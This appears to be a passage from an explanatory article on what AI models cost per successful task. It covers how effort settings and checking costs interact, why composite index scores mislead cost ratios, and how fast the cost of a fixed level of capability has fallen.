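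| Model | Two-digit addition | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.00005 | $18.58 | $15.33 |
| GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $14.07 | $14.01 |
| o1 | $0.019 | $8.07 | $2.85 |
| o3-mini | $0.0011 | $8.18 | $2.03 |

For addition, o1 cost about 400 times as much as the small Llama model. On the AIME mathematics test, o1 cost less than a fifth as much as Llama, mainly because the expert so often had to do the work in Llama's place.

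Erol and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that large models without special training in reasoning were the best value for tasks that depend on knowledge. Those models were the cheapest on BBQ, a test of social bias, but o1 was the cheapest on GPQA Diamond.

They also found that having a model answer several times and take a vote, or revise its own work, rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the cost. Sun and colleagues' method of retrying only after a failed check did save money.

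### An index score is not a pass rate

Astra's index score of 57 includes an Elo rating, partial credit and points for declining to answer, so it isn't the share of tasks that Astra completed. Dividing Astra's $6.24 by 57% gives $10.95, but that isn't the cost of a success.

Which model looks cheaper by such a ratio can change even if the models stay the same. Suppose model A scores 50 and costs $1.00, while model B scores 60 and costs $1.21. A looks slightly cheaper, at $2.00 per 100 index points against $2.02 for B. But the evaluator could reasonably have started its conversion of AA-Briefcase ratings at 1000 instead of 500. If both models are rated above 1000, each would then lose 3.75 index points, and B would look cheaper, at $2.15 against $2.16 for A.

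The Pareto frontier doesn't have this problem. It depends only on how the models rank on score and on cost, so subtracting the same number of points from every model's score doesn't change it. A buyer who wants to know the cost per successful task should use a single benchmark with pass-or-fail tasks similar to the buyer's own work.

### When the more expensive setting is cheaper

Retrying requires someone or something to check each attempt, and that has a cost too:

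cost per success = (cost per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ pass rate

Here is what a buyer would pay for work on which Opus 4.8 had the same costs and pass rates as on ARC-AGI-2:

| Cost of each check | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | **$2.70** | $3.33 | $3.80 |
| $1 | **$4.31** | $4.73 | $5.19 |
| $5 | $10.74 | **$10.31** | $10.74 |
| $20 | $34.84 | **$31.24** | $31.55 |
| $100 | $163.42 | $142.86 | **$142.54** |

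Low effort is cheapest when a check costs less than about $3, and medium is cheapest from there to about $59. For an employee who costs $60 an hour, $3 pays for three minutes of work. So low effort suits code that an automated test can check for almost nothing, while a contract that a lawyer must read probably justifies paying for at least medium. The $59 threshold is as uncertain as the $85 figure, since both depend on the same tiny gain.

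If nobody checks the answers, there are no retries, and the buyer bears the harm from every error:

cost per task = cost per attempt + (1 − pass rate) × harm per error

Medium effort then costs less than low once an error does more than $7.51 of harm, and high costs less than medium above $85. These thresholds equal the cost of an extra success, because each extra success prevents one error. The average cost per success is useful when failures are easy to catch, but the cost of an extra success matters more when they aren't.

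Most real checks fall between these cases. Suppose a check costs $1, accepts every correct answer and catches 90% of wrong ones, and the buyer retries until an answer is accepted. At low effort, 5.7% of accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 3.8% at medium effort. Medium effort would be cheaper overall if each undetected error cost more than about $25.

All these calculations assume that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If the model fails the same tasks every time, retrying only adds cost, and the buyer should switch to a stronger model or a person after one or two failures.

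The chart also leaves out the cost of waiting, since Artificial Analysis plots time separately. Astra takes 9.4 minutes per task at extra-high effort and 19.2 minutes at max effort, where it scores two index points higher. If an employee paid $60 an hour has nothing else to do while waiting, the extra 9.8 minutes cost $9.80, more than the $6.24 for the whole task's tokens.

### Does the same intelligence get cheaper every year?

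In July, Artificial Analysis wrote that intelligence near the frontier had become two to three times cheaper in eight days. Two of its three comparisons involved accepting a slightly lower score:

| Before | After | How much cheaper | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, $2.75 | GPT-5.6 Sol, $1.04 | 2.6 times | −1 |
| GPT-5.5, $0.99 | Grok 4.5, $0.31 | 3.2 times | −1 |
| GLM-5.2, $0.32 | GPT-5.6 Luna, $0.21 | 1.5 times | 0 |

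With the score held fixed, the cost fell by about a third. That is still a very large drop for eight days.

The autumn figures are stronger evidence. On version 4.3 of the index, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.99 per task, its successor GPT-6 Sol cost $1.05, and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72. The score rose each time, by a total of five points, so the 64% drop in cost didn't come from accepting a weaker model. In November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra's launch, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score of 57 for roughly $0.94 per task, about 15% of Astra's cost.

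Extrapolating that last drop to a full year would imply that costs fall ten-thousandfold, which is absurd. Astra was near the top of the index when it came out, and the first models to reach a new level tend to be expensive. The fastest price drops often come soon afterwards, so a trend that starts from a new record will look steeper than one that starts from an ordinary score.

The rate also depends on the task. In the cost-of-pass results, replacing GPT-4o with the cheapest later model cut the cost by a factor of 6.9 on AIME but only 1.7 on GPQA Diamond. Erol and colleagues found that the lowest cost of solving complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025.

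Their measure can't rise, because they keep every earlier model as an option and take the lowest cost. But buyers can lose options, and if a company retires the cheapest model at some performance level, the cost of that level can go up. Artificial Analysis already lists GPT-6 Astra as deprecated.

To be reliable, a cost trend must also compare the costs of old and new models on the same tasks. Artificial Analysis charts a cost trend for set levels of its Progress Index, but it still uses the cost per Intelligence Index task, and those tasks have become longer.

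The claim is therefore well supported for a fixed score on fixed tests, but there is no single annual rate. The claim also doesn't mean that customers spend less. A company that ran 1,000 tasks a month with GPT-5.6 Sol would have paid $1,990. The same work would cost $720 with GPT-6.1 Sol, but if the lower price made another 2,000 tasks a month worth automating, the bill would rise to $2,160. The company would spend more than before if its use grew to more than about 2.8 times the original level.

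Spending also rises when customers move to better models instead of paying less for the same performance. In July, a company could get a score of 54 from Grok for under a third of what GPT-5.5 had cost. Switching from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5 would have nearly tripled its cost per task.
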